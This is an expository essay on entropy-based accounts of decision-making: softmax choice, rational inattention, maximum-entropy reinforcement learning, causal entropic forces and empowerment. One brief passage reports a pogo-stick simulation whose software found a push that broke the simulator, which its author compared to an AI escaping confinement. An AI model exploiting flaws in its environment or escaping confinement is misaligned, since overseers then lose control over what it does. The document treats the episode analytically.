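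The third requirement is the doubtful one, because losing a lottery is far more probable than winning it, yet nobody prefers to lose. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) gives this example and limits the requirement to events that the system itself chooses.

Even with that limit, the axioms rule out the ordinary rational agent. A walker who slightly prefers to carry an umbrella will always carry one, so the probability of leaving it behind is zero. The utility of leaving it behind would then have to be minus infinity, which the first requirement forbids. The axioms assume an agent whose choices are random in proportion to its preferences, but give no reason why an agent should be like that. Ortega warns that the resulting utilities are not those of standard decision theory.

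The 2012 paper more plausibly applies similar axioms to costs instead of desirability. Compressing a one-molecule gas into a fraction $p$ of its box takes work proportional to $-\ln p$. Ortega and Braun treat a decision as a similar narrowing of possibilities that requires similar work. They let the amount of work per unit of information vary, since turning a train around takes more work than moving a molecule. The physical minimum at room temperature is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules per bit, which is far too little to affect everyday decisions, so a temperature large enough to matter must have some other source.

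### The cost of deliberation

An entropy term could come from the effort of comparing options. Ortega's thesis describes a program that must pick the largest of the numbers 1 to 10, shuffled, but inspects only some of them. Inspecting one number gives an average result of 5.5, two give 7.3, three give 8.25 and all ten give 10. Each further inspection adds less, so if inspections take effort, the program should stop early. Ortega used relative entropy to measure how far the search moved the distribution of picks from uniform, and found that it rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of comparisons, with a correlation of 0.9991.

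Relative entropy is therefore a fair measure of effort in this example, but the search is still not a softmax rule. Ortega and Braun prove that the best of $\alpha$ random samples and a softmax choice with temperature $1/\alpha$ become exponentially close as $\alpha$ grows. But when $\alpha$ is large, both rules pick the best option nearly every time, so we learn little from the theorem about short searches, where randomness matters most.

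Short searches can differ greatly from softmax. Someone who draws three balls with replacement from an urn of ten, numbered 1 to 10, finds the 10 with probability 0.27. Renumbering that ball 1,000 would not change the probability, because the searcher responds only to rank, but it would make a softmax chooser at a fixed temperature much more likely to take the ball.

There is also a threat of regress, since finding the best trade-off between utility and thinking is harder than the original problem. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent does not solve this harder problem. It looks for the best option until its resources run out, and an outside observer can describe the result as if the agent had maximised free utility. On this account, the agent's choices are random because its search was cut short, not because it wanted entropy, and they would be less random if it had more resources.

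### Rational inattention

Economists have a related theory, in which the scarce resource is attention. Christopher Sims proposed in 2003 that people choose how much to learn about their circumstances and pay for it in proportion to mutual information. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) similarly treats relative entropy from prior beliefs as the cost of acquiring information. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied Sims's cost to choices between separate options. If information costs $T$ per nat, the best strategy takes option $a$ with probability

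$$p(a|u)=\frac{\bar p(a)\,e^{u(a)/T}}{\sum_b \bar p(b)\,e^{u(b)/T}}$$

where $u$ lists the true utilities and $\bar p(a)$ is how often the agent takes option $a$ averaged over everything it thinks might be true. This is the default-policy formula, except that the default follows from the agent's own beliefs and costs, so nobody has to supply it.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and each nat of information the agent gathers about them subtracts 0.5 from its utility. The agent should study the doors enough to choose correctly 88% of the time. Gathering that information subtracts 0.16, leaving an expected net utility of 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

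In the three-room example, the agent already knows every utility, so it has nothing to learn and always goes to room C, however much effort attention takes. An agent that values entropy would sometimes choose another room. Rational inattention therefore explains why people make mistakes that look like softmax choice, but it gives them no reason to value the randomness.

### Robustness

Brian Ziebart and colleagues helped to develop entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, from 2008. Researchers had noticed that the resulting policies often coped well with disturbances. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) describe a robot that learns to push a puck to a goal with nothing in the way, and then meets a barrier. The standard policy always used the same route and almost always hit the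 barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often went around it.

They also prove that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward when an adversary can alter the reward function within limits. A one-step case shows why. Two routes each bring a reward of 1. An adversary who knows the policy may cut these rewards by $d_1$ and $d_2$, where a negative cut is a rise, as long as the average of $e^{d_1}$ and $e^{d_2}$ is at most 1. If the agent always takes the first route, the adversary can cut its reward by almost $\ln 2$, to about 0.31, by greatly raising the reward on the second route, which the agent never collects. If the agent splits its choices evenly, the adversary can cut one reward only by raising the other at least as much, so the average reward cannot fall below 1. For $n$ equally constrained routes, the worst case is expected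 reward plus entropy minus $\ln n$.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, interpret the default-policy version as a similar game against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can lower the utility of the agent's actions, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The adversary's best strategy leaves the agent indifferent between its actions.

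Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee is weaker for barriers, which change what actions do. To protect a given reward against such changes, the designer has to train the agent on a more pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the original plus the entropy of the next state. Even then, the theorem gives only a lower bound on performance. They also say that the entropy bonus must be fairly large to give protection, and they don't claim that theirs is the best robust method.

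This is the best practical argument for the entropy term, and it is an argument from utility, because the agent randomises to get more reward in the worst case. When the agent is certain of the rewards and the effects of its actions, as in the three rooms, it has no such reason to leave room C.

### Should the entropy term be positive?

An agent may have reason to try actions that look inferior, since its estimates could be wrong, but it must still decide how much probability to give each action. In *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that gives up a fixed amount of expected utility to explore, and never gives a worse action more probability than a better one. They propose that it should minimise the entropy of these probabilities, which they interpret as avoiding risk.

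Suppose an agent has three actions, which lose 0, 1 and 2 units of utility, and it accepts an average loss of 0.1. Maximising entropy gives them probabilities of 90.8%, 8.4% and 0.8%. Epsilon-greedy choice, a reinforcement learning rule that usually takes the best-looking action and otherwise picks at random, gives 93.3%, 3.3% and 3.3% for the same average loss. It takes the best action more often than the entropy-maximising rule does, but also tries the worst one about four times as often. Which rule is better depends on how wrong the agent's estimates are likely to be, so a wish to explore is not enough to justify rewarding entropy.

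### Utility as log-probability

Some writers go further and suggest that utility was information all along. John Wentworth's essay *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) converts a utility function into a probability distribution over states of the world:

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{U(x)/T}}{Z}$$

Here $T$ can be any positive number, and $Z$ must be finite, which it always is with finitely many states. An efficient code for $P$ uses about $-\ln P(x)$ nats to describe state $x$, so it gives better states shorter descriptions. For someone who wants a house, a finished house would have a shorter description than a pile of lumber.

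Let $Q$ be the distribution over states that an action produces. The average description length is the cross-entropy

$$H(Q,P)=-\sum_x Q(x)\ln P(x)=\ln Z-\frac{1}{T}\sum_x Q(x)\,U(x)$$

$\ln Z$ is the same for every action, so the action with the shortest average description also has the highest expected utility. This equivalence is exact only if the average is weighted by $Q$ and the code is based on $P$.

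A small test shows how much this matters. There are two states, with utilities of 0.001 and 0. Action 1 reaches the better state with probability 0.99, and action 2 reaches it with probability 0.5. Expected utility favours action 1, by 0.00099 to 0.0005. At $T=1$ the distribution $P$ is almost even, at 0.50025 and 0.49975. Lower scores are better in each row:

| Quantity to minimise | Action 1 | Action 2 | Choice |
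|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy $H(Q,P)$ | 0.69266 | 0.69315 | Action 1 |
| Reversed cross-entropy $H(P,Q)$ | 2.306 | 0.693 | Action 2 |
| Relative entropy of $Q$ from $P$ | 0.637 | 0.0000001 | Action 2 |

The reversed version measures how well a code based on the action's results would describe outcomes drawn from $P$. Action 1 scores worse because it avoids the worse state so reliably that the code gives that state a long description, even though $P$ gives it a probability of nearly one half.

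The last row corresponds to the idea of making the world resemble the desired distribution. Relative entropy is cross-entropy minus the entropy of $Q$:

$$D(Q\|P)=H(Q,P)-H(Q)=\ln Z-\frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_x Q(x)\,U(x)+T\,H(Q)\Big)$$

Minimising it means maximising expected utility plus the temperature $T$ times the entropy of the results. Action 1 has the higher utility by 0.00049, but its results have only 0.06 nats of entropy, compared with 0.69 for action 2. The agent would therefore choose action 1 only if $T$ were below about 0.0008.

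Wentworth avoids this bonus by enlarging the state so that no action can change its entropy. In his example, someone chooses whether a coin or a die will determine a result. If both the coin toss and the die roll happen regardless, and the state includes both, its entropy is the same whichever one is chosen. Relative entropy then ranks the choices in the same order as expected utility.

Description length can also be a poor guide to how much is at stake. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a world with $2^{100}$ possible states, where a person likes a random three quarters of them. Confining the world to those states shortens its description by only 0.42 of 100 bits, whether the person mildly dislikes the rest or dreads them. Wentworth replied that utility has no absolute scale, and that the small reduction correctly reflects an easy target. The reduction is a reasonable measure of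 how narrow a goal is, but the difference between dislike and dread still affects which gambles the person should accept.

Another commenter noticed that active inference's expected free energy uses the same cross-entropy to express preferences. In both cases the distribution $P$ is another way of writing the agent's preferences, and someone has to decide which states it favours.

Entropy cannot determine which room this agent favours. Suppose the utility of 10 moved from room C to one of the end states in room A. At any temperature, softmax over the nine combinations of room and action would produce the same nine probabilities in a different order, so the entropy would be the same. The agent would now favour room A because the utilities had changed. Entropy can determine the direction by itself only if the utility term is removed, as it is in the maximum occupancy principle.

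## Causal entropic forces

In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which it could follow a wider variety of paths. Their proposal does not use utility. In simulations, this force produced behaviour that looked like balancing, tool use and cooperation.

### From entropy to a force

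Physicists call some ordinary forces entropic. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more coiled arrangements than straight ones, and random jostling moves them towards the coiled ones. The force equals the temperature multiplied by the entropy gradient, which is how quickly entropy rises as the system moves in a given direction.

For the rubber band, entropy measures the variety of arrangements at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure the variety of paths instead. A path $x(t)$ is everything the system does over a fixed time $\tau$, and they group together all the paths that start from the same present state $X$. The causal path entropy of that state is

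$$S_c(X,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

The integral covers every possible path, and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ converts the result into physical units. The force at the present state $X_0$ is

$$F(X_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

The force has only two free parameters. The causal path temperature $T_c$ sets its strength, and $\tau$ is the time horizon.

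A simple example is a walker in a corridor of five squares. It moves one square at each step, choosing at random between the available moves, of which there are two on squares 2, 3 and 4 but only one on squares 1 and 5. Over two steps, the entropy of its path is 2 bits starting from square 3, 1.5 bits from square 2 and 1 bit from square 1, so the force points towards the middle. With a horizon of one step, squares 2, 3 and 4 all have 1 bit, so the force doesn't favour any of them over the others.

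Wissner-Gross and Freer list three cases in which the force vanishes:

- The dynamics are the same everywhere, as in an endless corridor.
- The horizon shrinks to zero.
- The system and its environment are both deterministic, so each state leads to exactly one path.

In the simulations, a heat bath at temperature $T_r$ gives the forced parts of the system small random kicks at regular intervals. The force on coordinate $j$ then becomes

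$$F_j=-\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int f_j(0)\,\Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

where $f_j(0)$ is the first kick. In effect, this averages the possible first kicks, with more weight on those that lead to more varied paths. The paths come from random kicks and ordinary mechanics, without the causal entropic force itself. Their variety covers the whole system, including objects that the force does not act on.

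### The four simulations

The simplest system was a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force acted on both components of the particle's momentum and pushed the particle to the centre, the position farthest overall from the walls. Ordinary diffusion would also eventually bring the particle's average position to the centre, but its most likely position would remain its starting point.

In the second simulation, a pole hung down from a cart and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole upright and kept it there, with a sway that Wissner-Gross and Freer compare to a standing person's. They explain that an upright pole takes less energy to swing to any other angle, which gives the system more possible paths. A pole that whirled erratically would also pass through many angles, but the bias in its direction would limit the variety of its angular momentum.

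The tool puzzle copied experiments with chimpanzees and crows. Disc I represented the animal and was too large to enter a narrow tube that held a small disc, III. Another small disc, II, lay outside the tube. The force acted on disc I, which knocked disc II into the tube, where disc II hit disc III and freed it. Disc I could then push disc III around.

The cooperation puzzle copied experiments in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants pull both ends of a rope to fetch an object. Discs I and II were in separate compartments, and each was driven by its own causal entropic force. A string connected two light handles, one for each disc, and passed around a movable bar that supported disc III out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling both ends together exerted a much larger force on disc III than pulling them separately. They also started the two discs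 at unequal positions, so that success required good timing. The discs lined up, pushed both handles down together and brought disc III within reach.

These behaviours appeared when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough for the system. For the cart and pole, $k_BT_c$ had to exceed the energy needed to lift the hanging pole, and $\tau$ had to exceed the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross claimed that the software "self-determines what its own objective is". Nobody programmed the cart to raise the pole, but Wissner-Gross and Freer did choose the quantity to maximise, the parts of the system that the force acted on, and the force's strength and horizon.

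### The three rooms

The three rooms have no continuous positions, so there is no gradient to calculate. The closest equivalent to following one is to enter the room with the highest path entropy, assuming, as the simulations do, that actions inside it are random. Room A's four equally likely end states give 2 bits, room B's eight give 3 bits, and room C's single one gives 0 bits.

The agent therefore enters room B, where its action does not affect the result. If a path included the action as well as the end state, room B would lead by more, with 5 bits against 2. Room C's utility of 10 does not affect the agent's choice at any temperature.

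This counts against using causal path entropy to measure an agent's freedom, because a control panel that gives unpredictable results can score higher than one that works. A commenter in the online discussion thread *Causal Entropic Forces*, from a group working with Daniel Polani, called the proposal essentially identical to empowerment, which Polani and others had studied for years. The motives are similar, but the measures differ because empowerment excludes randomness that the agent cannot control.

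### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that in the systems Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated, causal path entropy is the same everywhere and the force should be zero. When each state depends only on the one before it, the entropy of a path of $N$ steps is a sum over those steps:

$$S(x_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\big[s_t(x_t)\,\big|\,x_0\big]$$

Here $s_t(x)$ is the entropy of the next state if the present state is $x$. The random kicks in the simulations have the same spread wherever the system is. Gravity and momentum affect where the next state is likely to be, but not how spread out the possibilities are. So $s_t$ is the same for every state, and every starting point has the same path entropy, which therefore has no gradient.

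The force towards the middle of the corridor disappears if the walker tosses a coin at each step and stays put when the coin sends it into a wall. Every square, including the end squares, then has two equally likely results, so every step adds 1 bit of entropy. The original corridor produced a force only because its walls removed one of the random moves.

Kappen considers whether the walls could explain the simulations. If walls absorbed the paths that reached them, entropy could depend on position, but he says the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. He points out that the simulated walls are elastic, and argues that bouncing only mirrors a path and so doesn't change the entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation, however, gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. That might produce a force towards the centre of a box, but it is harder to see how it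 would favour an upright pole.

Kappen also finds that the path entropy diverges as the time steps shrink towards continuous time. Relative entropy stays finite and can vary with position, but it must be measured against a second set of dynamics, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify. Ortega and Braun's default policy raised the same difficulty.

Kappen allows a possible exception when an observer sees only some of a system's parts. The next observation may then depend on more than the present one, and the sum over steps no longer applies. This might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but he says it cannot explain the particle or the pole.

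A program might also get these results by measuring the spread of the final states instead of the entropy of whole paths. Suppose an upright pole's lean doubles at each step, a hanging pole's lean halves, and each step adds a normally distributed kick with a variance of 1. Both poles have the same path entropy, as Kappen's argument implies. But if both start with no lean, after three steps the variance is 21 for the upright pole and 1.3 for the hanging one, so the upright pole's final lean has 2 more bits of entropy. An agent that maximised the spread of final states would therefore have a reason to raise the pole. This measure is reasonable, but it differs from the published formula.

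### Are the discs using tools?

Another commenter in the discussion thread objected to the description of the tool puzzle, arguing that anyone can run a simulation, see where the discs end up, and then label them a hand, a tool and a piece of food to make the result look intelligent. The commenter added that much of the intelligence lay in choosing beforehand which quantity to maximise.

The first charge is partly unfair, because Wissner-Gross and Freer designed the puzzle to resemble real animal experiments. But nothing in the simulation makes disc III food. They say disc I frees it because a loose disc increases the variety of possible paths. A crow that extracted food would eat it, removing a movable object and reducing that variety.

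A better test would separate seeking food from maximising the variety of possible paths. For example, disc III could block a doorway once freed, reducing that variety. A hungry animal would still have a reason to extract the food, but the causal entropic force would favour leaving the disc in the tube.

### A law of physics or a control rule?

Wissner-Gross and Freer write that their force can act directly on a system's parts like any real microscopic force, and suggest a potentially universal model of adaptive behaviour. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) replied that he had published their main relations in 2004. His equations also multiply a temperature by the gradient of an entropy, but he uses the entropy of the system's possible states rather than that of its future paths, which Wissner-Gross and Freer use.

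That difference makes the force hard to accept as physics. Random jostling moves the molecules in a rubber band between arrangements without any forecast. A causal entropic force depends on what could happen over the next $\tau$ seconds, so something must work out the possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest an analogy in which whole paths change into one another, but they describe this collection of paths as hypothetical. The science writer Philip Ball, who was otherwise sympathetic to the work, noted that there was no real reason why the force should control the particles and that the researchers had simply imposed it (Ball, 2013). As Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) puts it, the simulated agents get a glimpse of the future that living things generally do not. Wissner-Gross told the magazine that he was working on a biologically plausible mechanism.

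Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the research in the *New Yorker*, arguing in part that its physics was made up. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, answered that physicists often study invented laws to learn which features of a theory matter. He quotes Davis as saying that the disagreement partly reflected a difference between disciplines. In Davis's view, physicists might like a single equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence, but he and Marcus wanted explanatory or computational power and cared very little about parsimony.

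Ball came to share their scepticism about the publicity, though he found the published paper much more modest. A promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, claimed that its software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball asked whether it had actually made money or only performed acceptably in a simple simulated market.

Marcus and Davis's objection succeeds against the claim that the simulations reveal a law of nature, since imposing a force on a simulation cannot show that the force exists in nature. The objection is weaker against the proposal as a control rule. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could learn a model of its world, use the model to sample possible futures, and choose its movements based on those samples. They add that natural selection might favour such agents because they would cope better with change.

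This kind of control rule can fail if the model has faults. In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross described an earlier experiment in balancing a pogo stick, where the software found a way of pushing that broke the simulation. He compared this to an artificial intelligence trying to escape from confinement. A more cautious reading is that maximising path entropy, like maximising anything else, can exploit mistakes in a simulator.

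### Reproduction and later work

Wissner-Gross and Freer promised to release their simulation software. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Entropic Forces* reproduces the notes from another programmer's attempt, begun in 2017, to recreate the particle in a box. The programmer admits in the notes that the code cannot reproduce the result reliably and that an error sends a sample step in the wrong direction. The program also moves the particle towards its most likely future state, which is not the published rule. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against the original simulation.

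Some later work kept the mathematics of paths but dropped the claim about a force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle as a statement about an observer's knowledge, much as Jaynes would. The observer assigns equal probability to every available future path and uses this to calculate the probability of each next move. In the original corridor, a walker on square 2 has three possible two-step paths, and two of them begin with a move towards the middle. The observer therefore gives that move a probability of 2/3, a forecast that can be checked against behaviour.

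Other researchers kept the control rule. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that estimate the causal path entropy at their current location and move in the direction that increases it. Populations of these agents form spatial patterns without being instructed to.

Agents that seek varied paths do not always balance a pole upright. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) tested a maximum occupancy agent on a cart and pole, where the episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. The agent kept swinging the pole from side to side through a wide range of angles. A reward-seeking agent in the same system, rewarded at any permitted angle, kept the pole close to upright for most of a long episode.

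Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, cite the 2013 work when they link intelligent behaviour to the border between stability and chaos. Their agent looks for states where small disturbances would grow quickly if left uncorrected, but where feedback can control them. In the two-pole example, disturbances to the upright pole grow at 1 bit per step, while those to the hanging pole die out and score 0. The measure therefore favours the upright pole even when the random kicks are the same everywhere, which avoids Kappen's objection. Shah and Tiomkin report that it also led a simulated humanoid to right itself and stay standing without external reward.

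## Empowerment as control over future states

In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment, the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions could send to its later sensor readings. Unlike causal path entropy, empowerment does not count variety that the agent cannot control.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a function that could guide an organism or robot when it has no specific goal. They noted that chimpanzees seek status, people and states seek money and power, and players of board games such as Othello benefit from having many moves available. Each of these lets the agent do many different things later if it wants to. They summarised the resulting rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Because the rule applies only when everything else is equal, it does not claim that options are worth more than a goal the agent already has.

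### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Information theory describes a communication channel by the probability of each received signal, given each transmitted one. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its later sensor reading as the received one. A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the transmitted signals could achieve. For an agent in state $s$ that looks $n$ steps ahead, empowerment is

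$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\,|\,s)$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the next $n$ actions and $S_n$ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, without reacting to anything it senses on the way. For a single action with result $S'$, the mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

$$I(A;S'|s)=H(S'|s)-H(S'|A,s)$$

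The first term is the variety of the results. The second is how unpredictable the result remains once the action is known. In the three rooms, with sensors that identify every end state, the best the agent can do is:

| Room | Variety of results | Unpredictability given the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| B | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| C | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

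An agent that seeks empowerment therefore enters room A, regardless of the utility of 10 in room C.

Partial control gives values in between. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each leads to its own state with probability 0.9 and to the other action's state with probability 0.1. Choosing each action half the time gives 0.53 bits, the same as for the lamp that does the opposite of its switch one time in ten. No other way of choosing gives more, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits.

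Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the "up" position of a switch turns a lamp on in one building and off in another, and "down" does the opposite. Someone who knows which building they are in has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, but someone who thinks the two equally likely has none, because either position gives them an even chance of light. Salge and colleagues report a general proof that average empowerment cannot fall when an agent can distinguish more of the situations it might be in.

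Klyubin and colleagues suggest representing death by assuming that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect. A dead agent then has zero empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to avoid predators even without a separate penalty for dying.

### Potential control and exercised control

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, which may differ greatly from what it does. The agent with two unreliable actions has 0.53 bits of empowerment however it behaves. The control it exercises, measured as the mutual information between its actions and their results, is also 0.53 bits if it chooses both equally often, but falls to 0.21 bits if it takes one action 90% of the time and to zero if it always takes the same action.

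Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that empowerment depends on the state, the world's dynamics and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. So an agent can increase its empowerment only by moving to a state that has more, not by behaving differently in its current state.

An agent that seeks empowerment usually chooses its actions greedily. At each step it predicts which states each action could lead to, calculates their empowerment, and takes the action with the highest expected empowerment. It uses the action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity only to calculate empowerment, so it need not act at random.

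An agent that seeks empowerment may never use it. When the agent is outside the three rooms and looks two steps ahead, it can reliably bring about six distinguishable results: any of the four end states in room A, some end state in room B, or the one in room C. Its empowerment there is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits, which is more than it would have inside any room. It would therefore have no reason to enter a room if the rules let it wait outside.

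Belikov describes a related problem, in which an agent gets stuck flipping a switch with a great many settings. A possible remedy is to give the agent limited energy and make its actions less reliable as the energy runs out. Its empowerment would then fall unless it left the switch to recharge. Belikov proposes this as an experiment, so it is not yet evidence that the remedy works.

### Calculating the capacity

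If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. If results are uncertain, the calculation must find the best probabilities for the actions. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, named after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who published it separately in 1972:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out the overall probability $p(s')$ of each result under these action probabilities.
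3. For each action, calculate how far its results differ from the overall results, using relative entropy:

$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|a)\log_2\frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}$$

4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of $d(a)$, weighted by the action probabilities, has almost stopped changing. That average is the empowerment.

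Suppose button 1 always turns on a red light, while button 2 turns on a green light half the time and the red light otherwise. With equal probabilities, $d$ is 0.415 for button 1 and 0.208 for button 2, which average 0.311 bits. Button 1 has the higher $d$, so the algorithm raises its probability to 54%, and the average rises to 0.317. Further rounds bring button 1's probability close to 60% and the average close to 0.322 bits. At 60%, both buttons have the same $d$, and no further change in the probabilities can raise the average.

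### Boxes, mazes and sensors

Klyubin and colleagues first calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless grid of squares. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and it could sense its own position. From every square it could reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment was always $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits.

They then added a box. When the box was immovable, empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because the box put a few squares out of reach. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 distinguishable combinations of positions. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, because the agent could not detect the additional changes it could make near the box.

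Their other test was a ten-by-ten maze. Over five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) in the most enclosed squares to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares) in the most open. Squares with high empowerment over ten steps also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so calculating only ten steps ahead gave a rough guide to which squares were central.

Salge and colleagues report that Anthony and others found a similar link in a box-pushing world and in random networks. The link fails when something important lies beyond the horizon, such as a box too far away to reach in time. These experiments are also simple tests of the theory, because every action had only one possible result and empowerment measured only how many positions the agent could reach. The maps showed where empowerment was high, but they did not show an agent using them to achieve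 anything.

Later experiments used empowerment to design agents' bodies. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world with a marker substance that became more concentrated towards the centre. An evolutionary algorithm varied the number and placement of an agent's sensors, selecting for high empowerment with a small penalty for each sensor. Near the centre, the evolved sensors located it in two dimensions, but far away they detected little more than its direction.

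*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests that a quantity like empowerment could identify the preferred direction in which an organism's sensors and movements evolve or adapt. The sensor experiment shows that selecting for empowerment can produce sensible designs, but because the algorithm selected for it directly, the experiment cannot show that natural selection favours it.

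### Why empowerment is hard to compute

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Five actions give almost 10 million sequences over ten steps and about 95 trillion over twenty. In a predictable world, a program can avoid most of this work by listing the positions it can reach. In a noisy one, it must estimate the results of each sequence and compare them all in every round of the algorithm.

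Another difficulty is that empowerment can be infinite when actions and sensors are continuous. If an agent could set a lever to any exact position and a sensor could read it perfectly, a single setting could carry unlimited information, because a real number can have endlessly many digits. The designer therefore has to limit the precision of the actions or sensors, and even then there is no general formula for the capacity.

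Salge and colleagues review several approximations:

- Pruning keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends them from where they end, and prunes again. This reaches longer horizons but can discard useful sequences.
- Binning divides continuous readings into intervals. Suppose a program rounds positions to whole numbers and an agent moves 0.2 at a time. The agent then appears to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, because only at 1.5 can a small move change the rounded number.
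- Monte Carlo sampling simulates many results of each sequence and estimates the information from them. It avoids artificial boundaries but needs a model of the noise, and it was too slow for robots to use as they moved.
- Linear approximation assumes that results change in proportion to actions, with normally distributed noise. Established formulas for radio channels then give the capacity quickly, but the answer is reliable only if the actions are small enough for the assumption to hold.

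Machine learning offers another approach, which Belikov explains. Mutual information is symmetrical, so a program can measure how well someone could guess the action from its result, instead of how well they could predict the result from the action. It trains a model $q$ to guess the action from the states before and after it. This gives a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a|s,s')-\log\pi(a|s)\big]\;\le\; I_\pi(A;S'|s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}_1(s)$$

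Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $I_\pi$ is the control it has under that policy. If the agent chooses each of the four actions in room A with equal probability, and the model always assigns the true action a probability of 0.9, the estimate is $\log_2(0.9/0.25)$, or 1.85 bits, compared with a true value of 2 bits. In room B the end state gives no information about the action, so the best model assigns each action a probability of 1/4 and the estimate is zero.

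Adding up one-step estimates can understate an agent's control over several steps. In an example from Belikov, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, then sees a 1 if its choices differed and a 0 if they matched. If it chooses at random, an observer who knows only one choice can't predict the result any better than chance, but one who knows both can predict it with certainty. Two-step empowerment is therefore 1 bit, while the one-step measures sum to zero.

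### Poles and a more general formula

Balancing a pole became a standard test for empowerment, as it did for causal entropic forces. Early work used binning or Monte Carlo sampling. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, developed a faster method based on the linear approximation, together with a formula that covers several related measures:

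$$\mathcal{C}(x_0)=\max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{T_a-1}|x_0)} I\big(X_{T_a+\Delta T},\dots,X_{T_e};\,A_0,\dots,A_{T_a-1}\,\big|\,x_0\big)$$

The agent starts in state $x_0$ and acts for $T_a$ steps. After a gap of $\Delta T$ steps, the measure takes in all the states up to the horizon $T_e$. Different settings give different measures:

- Empowerment lets the agent act at every step and counts only the final state.
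- "Kicked" causal entropic forcing gives the agent one action and counts every state from then until the horizon.
- The controlled Lyapunov exponent comes from one action and a single state in the distant future. A Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which a small disturbance grows, and this version includes only disturbances that the agent can cause.

The formula does not contain Wissner-Gross and Freer's original measure. Tiomkin and colleagues say the kicked version maximises how strongly the future responds to the agent's action and excludes variety the agent does not control. Room B scored 3 bits under the original measure but scores zero under the kicked version.

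The simplified pole, whose lean doubles at each step when it is upright and halves when it hangs, shows why these measures favour balancing. Suppose the agent gives the pole three pushes whose variances sum to at most 1, then reads its lean through a sensor whose errors have a variance of 1. The upright pole multiplies the three pushes by 4, 2 and 1, and the hanging pole multiplies them by 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The linear method squares and adds these multipliers:

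$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{up}}=\tfrac12\log_2(1+21)=2.23\text{ bits},\qquad \mathfrak{E}_{\text{down}}=\tfrac12\log_2(1+1.31)=0.60\text{ bits}$$

The kicked version gives the same two numbers if the agent makes one push with a variance of 1 and reads the lean after each of the three steps.

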